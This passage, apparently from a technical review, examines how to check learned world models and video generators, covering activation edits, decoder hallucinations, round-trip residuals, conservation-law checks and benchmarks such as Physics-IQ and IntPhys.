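An edit can fail to change the prediction because the model doesn't use the quantity. But the edit may also have been too small or in the wrong direction, or it may have left other copies of the information unchanged. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated some of these possibilities in DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, a transformer world model. They used the cart-pole task, the survival game Crafter and the platform game CoinRun.

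Yao and colleagues first let each model predict four frames by itself, so that errors could build up. They then edited the model's activations once and let it continue for eight more steps. They scored how well the predicted frames matched the real ones in the features that matter, such as the outline of the cart and pole or the terrain in CoinRun. The unedited rollout used the same actions and random numbers, so any difference between the two rollouts came from the edit.

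The reference edit replaces the chosen activations with those that the model computes from the real observation at that moment. This shows whether a correction at that place can help at all, but it isn't a usable correction method because it requires knowing the answer. The table compares this replacement with an edit calculated by inverting the probes. Each entry is the average gain over the eight later steps, in percentage points.

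| Model | Edit | Crafter | Cart-pole | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | inverted probes | +0.21 | −0.13 | +0.02 |
| DIAMOND | reference | +10.76 | +9.01 | +4.14 |
| DreamerV3 | inverted probes | +0.19 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| DreamerV3 | reference | +1.24 | +0.92 | +1.20 |
| STORM | inverted probes | +2.06 | +0.02 | −0.05 |
| STORM | reference | +3.62 | +8.90 | +3.35 |

The reference edit helped in all nine cases, while the probe edit did almost nothing in eight. With only the probe edits, one might have concluded that these models ignore the cart's outline or the terrain. The reference shows that the edited activations do affect later predictions, and that the probes did not provide the right change to them. (Another probe-based edit, which simply combined the probes' directions, achieved +2.25 for DIAMOND in CoinRun, so probes are not useless for this purpose.)

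Yao and colleagues tested eight other ways of calculating an edit and found different reasons for failure. For one method applied to DIAMOND in Crafter, the edit was mostly too small, and even the reference direction helped little at that size. For another method applied to DreamerV3 in the same game, the edit was large enough but its direction was wrong, since the reference direction at the same size improved the predictions. There may also have been too little training data, with only 15 to 36 events per task. Of the 90 combinations of method, model and task, 68 did worse on the test data than in validation.

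The reference edit replaces everything in the chosen activations, so its success doesn't show that the model uses any particular quantity. A more specific test would take the replacement activations from a frame that differs from the original in only one quantity, such as the ball's position, and compare the new rollout with what the game does from that frame.

The effect of a successful edit can also fade. In one STORM rollout of CoinRun, the reference edit raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later it was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the edit. Measuring accuracy at only one of these steps would have missed either the large initial gain or the later decline.

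To find where the remaining effect was stored, Yao and colleagues reset parts of the state to their unedited values one step after the edit. In DreamerV3, resetting the random part of the latent state left most of the later effect in place, but resetting the part that carries memory forward removed it. An edit to the random part can therefore enter the memory within one step, so the memory is the more promising place to intervene when testing whether DreamerV3 uses a quantity over a long rollout.

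Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, looked for the parts of the network that memory depends on. The method searches for small sets of parameters that can perform the task alone, and some sets kept full performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. Attempts to change the agent's behaviour through these parameters succeeded 90% of the time on average. This effect was measured in the agent's behaviour rather than in a probe's output, so the edits reached something the agent uses. But the parameters have no names or units, so researchers would still need probes or decoded images to find out what the memory contains.

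## When does a decoded image mislead?

Probes and edits deal with one quantity at a time, so checking a whole predicted scene still requires looking at a decoded image. The decoder learned from encoded real frames, $h(x)$, but in a rollout it receives predicted latent states, $\hat z$. These may be unlike any state in its training data, so even a sharp image may mislead.

Image generators have the same weakness, because they also decode latent states generated by a network rather than encoded from a photograph. Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this the decoder train-generation mismatch in *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models*. In a world model, the mismatch can grow with every predicted step. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) measures the distance between predicted latent states and those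 encoded from the actual observations. On 64 test recordings, this distance grew until it levelled off near the normal spread of the model's latent states. The decoded predictions were accurate only early on, while the predicted and encoded states were still close.

A large distance between the predicted state and the encoding of the actual observation can mean that no observation would produce the predicted state, in which case the decoder hasn't been trained on states like it. It can also mean that the model has predicted an ordinary state that belongs to a different moment. The decoder will then render the state accurately, but the image will show the wrong moment.

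A decoder returns an image even when the input is unfamiliar, because it has no output that means "this state makes no sense". *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (2022) compared 19 autoencoders (encoder-decoder pairs) on ten sets of images. Those with fairly small latent states seemed able to reconstruct unfamiliar images only as familiar ones, while those with enough latent dimensions produced an unfamiliar image that differed from the input. If world models behave the same way, a clean image from a compact latent state, such as LeWorldModel's 192 numbers, deserves more suspicion than one from DINO-WM's 75,000.

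*One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) checks how much the mismatch distorts measurements in JEPA models by comparing the error of decoded predictions with the latent distance, which doesn't depend on the decoder. Across 15 saved versions of a model for PushT, the average decoded error and the average latent distance had a correlation of 0.85. Across single predictions from one model, the correlation was 0.01. Decoded predictions may therefore be good enough for ranking models, but the decoded error of a single frame is a poor guide to its latent distance.

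### Four ways to get a bad frame

Suppose a dot passes through a doorway, but the decoded prediction shows it stuck at the wall. The encoder may have misplaced the doorway in the starting state, so the dynamics correctly predicted a collision with a wall that isn't there. Or the starting state may have been right, but the dynamics failed to move the dot through. Or the predicted state may have had the dot in the doorway, but the decoder drew it at the wall because few of its training frames showed a dot in a doorway.

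In a related case, the predicted state is fine and contains the dot's position, but the decoder draws an empty room. This probably happened to the ball in MuZero's decoded Breakout screens.

Good images can also mislead. *Mind the Gap* (2026) decoded the predictions of a LeWorldModel extended to plan at two levels. The images scored 33 dB and a structural similarity of 0.98 (1 is a perfect match), yet the controller often failed. The study concludes that planning or the choice of subgoals more likely caused the failures than a loss of visual information. That is reasonable, but the decoder's training included predicted latent states, so it could have learned to correct some of the model's mistakes. Average similarity can also be high when a small object is in the wrong place.

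### A box that the model had ignored

*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of an invented detail. Its model, LeWAM, predicts a robot's actions as well as the next latent state. LeWAM learned one task, Lift, from 200 human demonstrations with a robot arm. The researchers had added two grey boxes to every scene. The boxes were larger than the object to be lifted and wobbled without affecting anything.

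Hegde and colleagues froze LeWAM after training and fitted a decoder to its latent states. In the decoded rollouts, the boxes were either missing or in the wrong place. They believe the decoder hallucinated the misplaced boxes, and their probes support this. Linear probes predicted the boxes' positions from LeWAM's latent states with an R² of zero, compared with 0.81 for a version of Dreamer that has to reconstruct the boxes during training. If LeWAM's encoder discards the positions, the misplaced boxes can't come from errors in its dynamics.

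The linear probe doesn't settle whether the latent states encode the boxes' positions, because a nonlinear probe might find more, and even the linear probe's output had a correlation of 0.16 with the true positions. It is also odd that the decoder drew a box at all, because a decoder trained on squared error would normally blur an object whose position can't be determined from the latent state. The decoder may have memorised where the boxes were in particular demonstrations and copied them from the one with the most similar latent states. Decoding the training frames and new frames separately would test this.

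For PushT, Hegde and colleagues report that the T-shaped block was in the right place but its rotation was blurry, both in the predicted frames and in the decoded versions of the three real frames the model started from. The dynamics therefore cannot be the only cause of the blur.

### Three kinds of hallucination

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) studied such failures on a larger scale. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot arms, walking machines, mazes and arcade games. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks, largely following the design of Dreamer 4. The model's tokenizer compresses each frame into 4,096 numbers.

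They distinguish three kinds of hallucination, each with a different origin in the model:

- In a perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder replace an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. The reconstruction of a new maze might show the agent and the goal in the right places, but surrounded by the walls of a maze from the training data. This happens before the model predicts anything.
- In an action-marginalised hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action, so the model produces a plausible video whatever the controller does. Hansen and Wang test for this by swapping actions between recordings. If the one-step error rises by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.
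- In a scene-diverging hallucination, something impossible happens during a rollout. For example, the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point. The test is whether the rollout has a higher PSNR than simply repeating the last real frame. A rollout that drifts slowly without any impossible event can fail this test as well.

To predict where the model will hallucinate, Hansen and Wang use three signals that need no labels. One is the round-trip residual of the predicted latent state:

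$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - h(d(\hat z)) \rVert$$

If the decoder turns a strange latent state into a familiar picture, encoding that picture gives a familiar latent state that lies some distance from the original. The other two signals come from the dynamics model, which starts each prediction from random noise and refines it in steps. Flow instability measures how much the estimate of the finished state still changes in later steps. Seed variance measures how much predictions differ when they start from different noise.

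Busy scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each by $m$, the average change in the latent state from one frame to the next. On 9,000 test sequences from the training tasks, higher values of the divided signals went with worse rollouts. Each divided signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the rollout's PSNR gain over the repeated frame.

Hansen and Wang argue that agreement between three different signals is evidence that they measure something real. But all three contain the same $m$. When little moves in a scene, the small $m$ makes every signal large, and the repeated frame is also hard to beat. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect how much is moving. Their own comparison supports this. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a signal ranks a random failure above a random success (0.5 is chance).

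| Signal | Actions ignored | No better than a repeated frame |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, divided by motion | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, divided by motion | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Seed variance, divided by motion | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Scene motion alone is about as good as the three signals at detecting rollouts that do no better than a repeated frame, and slightly better than the round-trip residual. The signals add something beyond scene motion when detecting ignored actions.

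### Is hallucination a shortage of data?

Hansen and Wang's main claim is that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue", meaning that models hallucinate where they have seen too few examples. The most striking evidence comes from ten tasks they kept out of training, which the tokenizer reconstructed at only 17.3 dB, compared with 38.3 dB for familiar tasks. The squared error was about 124 times larger on the unfamiliar tasks, and the typical error per pixel was about 35 brightness steps out of 255, compared with 3 on familiar ones.

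They then collected 50 new trajectories for each of the ten unfamiliar tasks and ten familiar ones, and continued training. One collection method, labelled "curiosity" below, used the model to search for actions that would lead to a high round-trip residual, then ran them in the simulator. The table gives results on the unfamiliar tasks. The task score runs from 0 to 1, and purely random actions score 0.118.

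| New data | Networks retrained | Reconstruction (dB) | Rollout gain (dB) | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 17.21 | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | Dynamics | 17.21 | −11.29 | not given |
| No actions | Both | 34.74 | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | Both | 35.81 | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | Both | 36.05 | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert | Both | 35.86 | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | Both | 37.11 | +3.89 | 0.362 |

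Retraining the dynamics alone barely helped, so most of the error on unfamiliar tasks must have come from the tokenizer. Almost any new data fixed this. Even trajectories in which the controller did nothing improved reconstruction by more than 17 dB, because the tokenizer mainly needed images of the new scenes. Searching for high residuals improved rollouts by only 0.34 dB over random actions. It had a larger effect on the task score, although each score comes from only three episodes per task.

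Adding data therefore repairs perceptual hallucination in new environments, but poor data coverage may not be the only cause. Four ready-made tokenizers reconstructed the unfamiliar tasks almost as well as the familiar ones, or slightly better. The best, Wan 2.1, scored 36.6 and 36.5 dB. Their training sets were far larger, which fits the coverage explanation, but presumably didn't include these tasks either. Their architectures also differ from Hansen and Wang's. A network that encodes each small region of a frame separately can redraw a new maze from familiar pieces of wall, whereas one that summarises the whole frame may reproduce a familiar maze instead. Hansen and Wang didn't compare architectures trained on the same data, so their experiments can't separate the effects of data and architecture.

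The evidence is weaker for the other two kinds of hallucination. When Hansen and Wang sampled all 200 tasks equally often, instead of sampling all frames equally often, the model became more sensitive to actions and rollouts improved by 0.88 dB. But the number of frames hardly predicts failure, perhaps because some tasks vary much more than others. Distance to the nearest neighbours measures coverage more directly, yet it predicts diverging rollouts much less well than motion does.

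Gaps in the training data also don't fully explain the missing fireballs in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom model, because their absence depended on the randomness setting too. More likely, gaps in the data cause many hallucinations, while architecture and sampling affect how a model behaves in those gaps.

### Finding errors without drawing them

In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) look for hallucinations directly in the latent state, so the decoder cannot hide them. They use frozen DINO-WM models of two navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze.

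Their definition starts from the states that the environment can actually reach. Let $R(z_t)$ be the set of states that can follow $z_t$ under any action, and $R(z_t, a_t)$ the set that can follow under the chosen action. A prediction can go wrong in two ways:

$$\hat z_{t+1} \notin R(z_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat z_{t+1} \in R(z_t) \setminus R(z_t, a_t)$$

The left side shows an unreachable state, such as an agent inside a wall. The right side shows a wrong outcome of the action, such as an agent that moves left when the controller commanded it to move right, though each frame looks normal.

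To detect unreachable states, Alrasheed and colleagues take real transitions, add noise to the next latent state, and train a network to point from the noisy state towards the real one. The network also receives the current state, so it learns what can plausibly come next. Given a predicted state, it outputs a correction vector $s$. They use the length of $s$ to measure how suspect the prediction is. Because DINO-WM's latent state is a grid of patches, $s$ has a part for each patch, which also shows which patches look wrong. Adding $\sigma^2 s$ to the prediction, where $\sigma$ is the noise level, moves it towards a more plausible state.

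The detector reached an AUROC of 0.80 on Wall and 0.69 on PointMaze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simple Gaussian model of valid states. Alrasheed and colleagues labelled the half of the predictions with larger latent errors as hallucinated, so these scores measure how well the detector separates larger errors from smaller ones, which is only an indirect measure of how well it recognises impossible scenes.

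Errors in the predicted outcome of an action are harder to detect. Alrasheed and colleagues tried to detect them by inferring the action from the current and predicted states and comparing it with the real action, but this did no better than chance (AUROC 0.49). They explain that the world model had received the action as input, so even its bad predictions were usually consistent with that action.

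The network was better at locating errors, partly because the errors were concentrated in a few places. In long rollouts, the most suspicious fifth of the patches contained more than 80% of the total error. On a precision-recall measure where random guessing scores 0.50, the network scored 0.71 on Wall and 0.87 on PointMaze for locating the wrong patches.

Correction improved nearly every one-step prediction, but only slightly, reducing latent error by 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze. In rollouts, a single correction at the start had no lasting effect, so Alrasheed and colleagues applied it at every step. In their figures for Wall, the benefit shrank from 8.2% after one step to 3.5% after nine, although they describe it as roughly constant.

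The paper attributes this limit to geometry. The correction can push an agent out of a wall, but if the model has put the agent in the wrong part of an open room, that position is as valid as the true one, and nothing in the latent state shows which way to move the agent. The paper does not test whether the corrections help a controller.

### What survives the round trip

The round-trip residual doesn't detect these errors either. Suppose a model predicts a cart 10 cm too far to the left. The decoder draws the cart there, the encoder converts the drawing back into the same latent state, and the residual is close to zero. The residual measures whether a state resembles those the encoder and decoder were trained on, so it can be low even when the prediction is wrong.

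In *Sample-Aligned Decoders for Latent Generative Models*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how large this blind spot can be in an image generator. They compared 10,000 generated latent states with 10,000 encoded from real images. A round trip through the decoder and encoder changed the generated states by 1.6% of their squared length and the encoded ones by 1.7%, and a detector based on this change did no better than chance (AUROC 0.49). Yet a small neural network could tell generated states from encoded ones with an AUROC of 0.96, and almost as well after the round trip. The generated states were individually typical, but the generator produced some kinds too often and others too rarely.

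A world model's rollouts may depart from its training data more often than a good image generator's outputs do, so the residual could work better for world models. Hansen and Wang's results suggest that it catches some failures, but a low residual doesn't guarantee that a prediction is right.

A high residual can also be a false alarm. If the encoder receives only a single decoded frame, it cannot infer velocities, and even a perfect prediction fails the test. The encoder needs the same history of frames and actions that it had during training.

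Fang and colleagues and Lei and colleagues both deal with the mismatch by retraining the decoder on generated latent states until the images look more like real ones. This makes sense for image generation but is risky when checking a world model. Lei and colleagues note that their method repairs colour and texture but not wrong structure. Applied to a world model, it could remove odd textures that might have led a viewer to suspect an error, without correcting the position of a misplaced object.

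### Information that viewers cannot see

A round trip can also succeed when the intermediate image appears to lack details of the original. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports an example from CycleGAN, a pair of networks that translate between two kinds of images, here aerial photographs and maps. The networks are trained so that a photograph turned into a map and back matches the original. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was solid grey on the map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph.

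The first network had encoded the dots in the map as faint, fine-grained variations in brightness. Noise of about three brightness steps out of 256, too little for a person to notice, damaged the reconstruction nearly as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction. By adding an invisible signal to almost any map, the researchers could make the second network produce a photograph of their choice.

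This happened because many different photographs correspond to the same map, so a map without hidden information cannot contain enough detail to recover the original photograph. Similarly, many latent states can correspond to the same decoded frame, since the frame lacks velocities and anything else that the camera doesn't show. Training doesn't reward most world models for hiding this information in the frame, because it doesn't reward a successful round trip from latent state to image and back. Adding the round-trip residual to the training loss would reward hiding it, and the residual could then shrink without the visible image becoming more accurate.

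A simple precaution is to add slight noise to the decoded image, or compress it, before re-encoding it. If the residual rises sharply, the encoder was relying on details that a viewer cannot see. Some encoders are sensitive to noise anyway, so real frames should get the same treatment for comparison.

### Assigning a bad frame to its stage

If the decoded prediction $d(\hat z_{t+k})$ looks wrong and the real frame $x_{t+k}$ is available from a recording or simulator, the following steps narrow down the cause.

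1. Encode and decode the real frames from the start of the rollout and from the moment of the error, and look at these images before the predictions, as Bansal and colleagues recommend. If the fault is already visible, fit a probe or a second decoder to the same latent states. If either recovers the missing detail on new episodes, the original decoder failed to draw it. If neither does, the encoder has probably discarded it.

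2. If these images are good, compare their error with that of the rollout. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), encoding and decoding alone gave a mean squared pixel error of at most 0.00043, while rollouts gave at least 0.011. The ordinary reconstruction error was therefore far too small to explain the failures. The remaining suspects are the dynamics and the decoder's response to predicted states.

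3. Compare $\hat z_{t+k}$ with $h(x_{t+k})$ without drawing either. If they are close by the standards of neighbouring real frames, but their decoded images differ, suspect the decoder. If they are far apart, apply probes to find out which quantities differ. Probes can also fail on predicted states, and for this reason *Where World Models Break* (2026) attributes its measured errors in LeWorldModel to the model and probe together, not to the dynamics alone.

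4. To find where the dynamics went wrong, restart the rollout from each successive real frame. If one particular step fails even from a correct start, the error begins there. If every step is nearly right, small errors have accumulated. Then repeat the rollout with actions from another recording. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, this raised the pixel error by 62% to 102% on familiar data but only 20% to 26% on unfamiliar data. If the error hardly changes, the model is ignoring the actions.

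5. Replace the output of the suspected stage with the correct latent state and let the model continue. This matters because the largest error need not be the one that does the damage. Lee and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, degraded a planner's sensor input in ten ways and found that some large changes in the encoding faded in later stages, while smaller ones persisted to the outcome. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) assigns a failure to the earliest stage that corrupts something relevant, and leaves the cause open if no single stage can be identified. Requiring that a correct replacement also repairs the later frame makes this rule safer.

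6. Without a recording, decode the same predicted state with two separately trained decoders and measure its round-trip residual. If the decoders disagree about an object, at least one of them is guessing. A high residual is a reason to distrust the image, provided that the encoder has the history it needs. But if the decoders agree and the residual is low, the state may still be a familiar one that could never follow from the last, and only knowledge of the environment can expose it.

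## How are decoded predictions checked against known laws?

A predicted state can look familiar even though it could never have followed from the previous one. To catch such errors, a tester checks the rollout against a known law of the environment. The tester decodes the rollout, extracts physical quantities, and uses them to compute a number that should stay at zero or constant if the law holds. After choosing a tolerance, the tester looks for the first step at which the number deviates by more than that.

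### A spring that gains energy

The frictionless spring from earlier, with mass and stiffness 1, has the energy

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}(q^2 + v^2)$$

which should not change after release. The learned matrix in that example multiplies $q^2 + v^2$ by 1.01 at every step. The energy therefore grows by 1% per step and by 35% over 30 steps, because $1.01^{30} \approx 1.35$.

Comparing single steps would hardly reveal this. If we pull the spring out to 1 and let go, the model's next state has position 1.000 and velocity −0.100, while a real spring would have 0.995 and −0.0998. After 30 steps, the model predicts a position of −1.15, while the real spring is at −0.99. In a decoded image, a mass that swings 16% too far could easily look right.

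The tolerance therefore has to apply to the total change in energy since release. The rollout never fails if the tester allows a 5% change between consecutive steps, but it fails at step 5 if the tester allows 5% in total. If the tester restarted the model from the true state at each step, they would find that every step, including step 5, adds the same 1%.

How the computed energy changes over time can help identify the cause of a violation. Steady growth suggests an error in the dynamics. If the energy instead oscillates in step with the swing, the error is probably in the probe. For example, if the dynamics are perfect but the velocity probe reads 10% too high, the computed energy rises by 21% and falls back twice in every swing, without growing in the long run.

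Constant energy is only weak evidence that a model's predictions are correct. Huang's collapsed pendulum model, in which the latent state never changed, would pass an energy check. So would a model whose spring oscillates too fast but keeps $q^2 + v^2$ constant. Checking that the position changes by about the velocity times the step length would reveal the second error.

### When the measurement is at fault

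A failed check may also be the decoder's fault, especially if the velocities come from decoded images. Suppose that the frames are 0.02 seconds apart and that each one shows the cart with a typical position error of 0.01 m, independent of the error in the next frame. The typical error in the velocity is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.01^2}}{0.02} \approx 0.7 \text{ m/s}$$

A position error of one centimetre is small for a decoded image, but it might make a cart moving at 1 m/s appear to move at 0.3 or 1.7 m/s. Its apparent kinetic energy would then be about a tenth of the true value or almost three times it. Acceleration estimates, which require three frames, are even worse, with a typical error of about 61 m/s², six times the acceleration of gravity.

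Averaging many such energies doesn't remove the problem, because squared errors are never negative. On average, the squared velocity comes out 0.5 m²/s² too high, even for a stationary cart. If the decoded images get blurrier during the rollout, the position errors grow and the cart seems to gain energy, even if the dynamics added none.

Fitting a straight line through 11 frames would reduce the velocity error to about 0.05 m/s, but would also smooth over any collision in those 0.2 seconds. If the latent state contains velocities, a velocity probe is usually better because it avoids subtracting two nearly equal positions.

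As with blurry images, the tester should first apply the same method to real frames that have been encoded and decoded. The tester can also use these frames to set the tolerance. If 1% of them exceed it, a perfect 30-step rollout still has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent errors. Several violations in a row are therefore much better evidence of a prediction error than one.

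### Four kinds of check

Most checks fall into one of the four groups in this table. The third column assumes that the tester has ruled out measurement errors.

| Check | Example | What a failure refutes | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation law | A frictionless spring keeps its energy | That the dynamics preserve the quantity | The timing, or whether anything moves at all |
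| Hard constraint | A pole keeps its length | That the predicted state is possible | Whether this state could follow from the last one |
| Symmetry | Mirroring the start and the pushes mirrors the rollout | That the model treats equivalent situations alike | Any error that is the same in both situations |
| Response to a disturbance | A push to the right moves the cart to the right | That the model has this cause and effect right | The size of the response, and other disturbances |

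A symmetry check compares two rollouts of the same model, so the tester doesn't need to know the equations. A model can pass the check for one symmetry and fail it for another, as the spring's learned matrix does. If we start the spring at −1 instead of 1, the matrix predicts the exact mirror image, so it passes. But a frictionless spring is also symmetric in time. If we run it for 30 steps from 1, reverse the velocity and run it for another 30, it should return to 1, but the learned matrix returns it to 1.35.

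Hard constraints are the easiest to apply because many of them need only one predicted state. *Physics-constrained deep learning postprocessing of temperature and humidity* (2022), a study of weather forecasts, counts a predicted relative humidity as a violation if it is below 0%, above 100%, or inconsistent with the other predicted variables. Building the constraint into the network's architecture eliminated these violations, apart from rounding. This is a good way to improve a forecast, but passing the check is then no longer evidence about what the network has learned, because the architecture ensures that it passes.

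### Comparing a prediction with a filmed experiment

Many everyday events have no short law to check a prediction against. For example, a rubber duck in the middle of a row of dominoes should stop the chain, but the equations for this would be very long. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed such experiments and compared the footage with generated videos in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, tests video generators, which are world models only in the looser sense, but the same comparison would work for decoded rollouts.

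The benchmark has 66 scenarios involving solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism. Motamed and colleagues filmed each one twice with three fixed cameras, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A generator receives up to the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that segment if it accepts single images. It usually also receives a short description of the scene. It must then generate the remaining five seconds.

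Four measures compare the result with the real continuation. Three of them mark every pixel that changes noticeably between frames as moving and compute the overlap between real and generated motion:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area moving in both videos}}{\text{area moving in at least one}}$$

The first measure counts where anything moved at any time, the second compares the videos frame by frame, and the third also accounts for how much motion there was at each place. The fourth is the mean squared error of the pixels.

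Physics-IQ uses the second take of each experiment to set how far a prediction may differ from the real footage. Two takes of the same experiment overlap by only 0.68 on the first measure and 0.54 on the second, because dominoes and splashes never behave exactly the same way twice. This level of agreement counts as 100 points. Of the eight models, VideoPoet scored highest with 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora scored lowest with 10.0.

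Sora's videos were nevertheless the most realistic. When Motamed and colleagues asked the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro which of two videos was generated, it was right only 55.6% of the time for Sora, compared with 86.9% for one version of Google's Lumiere. They found no significant correlation between realism and the Physics-IQ score. But they tested only eight models, so a correlation of the size they measured (0.46) could be due to chance, and the test could not rule out a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

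A generated video can show an impossible sequence of events even when each frame looks fine. In one scenario, someone lowers a burning match into a glass of water. In Runway Gen 3's continuation, a candle appears as the flame touches the water, and the match lights it.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean bad physics. Sora often cut to another camera angle despite instructions not to, which lowers every overlap measure. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) looked for more problems of this kind and found that, of the 198 test videos, 69 had unclear or wrong descriptions and 59 contained motion unrelated to the experiment, such as a rotating platform. They rewrote the descriptions, removed the unrelated motion, and changed the score so that every video and every measure counts equally. The table shows their results for six newer models.

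| Model | Original Physics-IQ | Physics-IQ Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

The two columns use different formulas, so the rankings matter more than the differences in points. Wan 2.2 fell from first to third place, partly because removing the unrelated motion lowered its score more than any other model's. Sora 2 gained the most from the better descriptions, which reduced its unwanted camera movements.

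A score for a model that runs on a company's servers may not apply to the version available a few months later. Sora 2 scored 40.6 on the new scale in a single run from October 2025, with the old descriptions, but by December it scored 16.0 under the same conditions. The October result would put it at the top of the table.

On either scale, all six models are far from matching a repeated experiment. But Physics-IQ can't identify which law a video breaks. Rädsch and colleagues point out that it doesn't test whether energy or momentum is conserved, and that it can penalise a video for showing a different but equally possible outcome. They describe another benchmark, Morpheus, that tests conserved quantities directly by fitting equations to the paths of objects in generated videos. It works only for objects with clear paths that a few numbers can describe, which excludes splashes and spreading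 ink.

### Measuring surprise without a decoder

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested a JEPA model without decoding anything, using the violation-of-expectation method from infant psychology. Infants tend to look longer at events that seem impossible to them, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen is removed.

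For a video model, the tester uses matched pairs of possible and impossible clips, like those from IntPhys. The model encodes the frames so far and predicts the latent states of the next ones. The tester then encodes the frames that actually follow and measures the distance:

$$S = \lVert \hat z - h(x) \rVert_1$$

Garrido and colleagues call this distance surprise. The model passes if the impossible clip has the higher surprise. This test requires no further training, unlike the probes that distinguish possible from impossible events using V-JEPA 2's layers.

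V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, chose correctly in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, 66% from GRASP and 62% from InfLevel-lab. Guessing would give 50%. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. These are best-case figures, since Garrido and colleagues chose the number of earlier frames that gave each model its highest score on each kind of event.

The results for single concepts are more informative than the averages. Garrido and colleagues compared five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA with twenty untrained networks, because even an untrained network can sometimes pick the right clip from superficial differences.

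| Concept and collection | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Objects don't vanish (IntPhys) | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects keep their shape (IntPhys) | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Objects need support (GRASP) | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity (GRASP) | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia (GRASP) | 62.0% | 54.3% |

The trained models were not significantly better than the untrained ones on colour, solidity and collisions in GRASP. They were also no better on gravity in InfLevel-lab, although they had passed the gravity test in GRASP. Passing on one set of clips therefore doesn't show that a model has learned gravity in general.

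Failures are hard to interpret too. If a model's measured surprise doesn't rise when one object passes through another, its dynamics may be wrong, or its encoder may have discarded the relevant detail. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the frame rate was too low to capture such events.

The test also depends only on which clip has the higher surprise. If the possible clip scores 5.0 and the impossible one 5.1, the model passes, even if both predictions are poor. A vanishing ball changes the latent state a great deal, but a spring that gains 1% of energy per step barely changes it. Surprise is therefore useful for testing whether a model distinguishes large violations from ordinary events, but it can't replace a calculation when the law is precise.

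### Disturbing a weather model

Weather is a good domain for precise checks because meteorologists have laws for almost every scale, from single storms to the whole globe. They also have ERA5, a reconstruction of several decades of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Huawei trained Pangu-Weather and DeepMind trained GraphCast on ERA5. Each model decodes its internal state into maps of pressure, temperature and wind at every step, and the next step starts from those maps. The maps are the forecast itself, so no separate decoder can misrepresent it.

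Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested how Pangu-Weather responds to disturbances. They started from the average weather of a season, $\bar x$, which is smoother than any day in the training data. To keep this average from changing by itself, they subtracted the change that the model $N$ would make to it in one step:

$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) - [N(\bar x) - \bar x] + f$$

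Without a disturbance, the right-hand side gives $\bar x$ again. Hakim and Masanam then changed the starting state in one region or added a small constant heating, $f$, and watched the effect spread. They expected the model to change the weather everywhere at once, because nothing in its training forces disturbances to spread at limited speeds, as real ones do.

In one experiment, researchers created a low-pressure area about five kilometres up by lowering the 500 hPa pressure surface by 100 metres over part of the North Pacific, without adding the wind that would normally circle it. After an hour, the model's air was flowing into the low at about 5 m/s. After three hours, the wind had reached 10 m/s and turned clockwise, as the Earth's rotation requires in the northern hemisphere. After six hours, it blew nearly parallel to the lines of equal height, and the dip in the pressure surface had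 shrunk from 100 to 58 metres. The timing is plausible, since a Foucault pendulum at that latitude takes about nine hours to make a quarter turn. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the equator, the wind turned more slowly, which is also correct.

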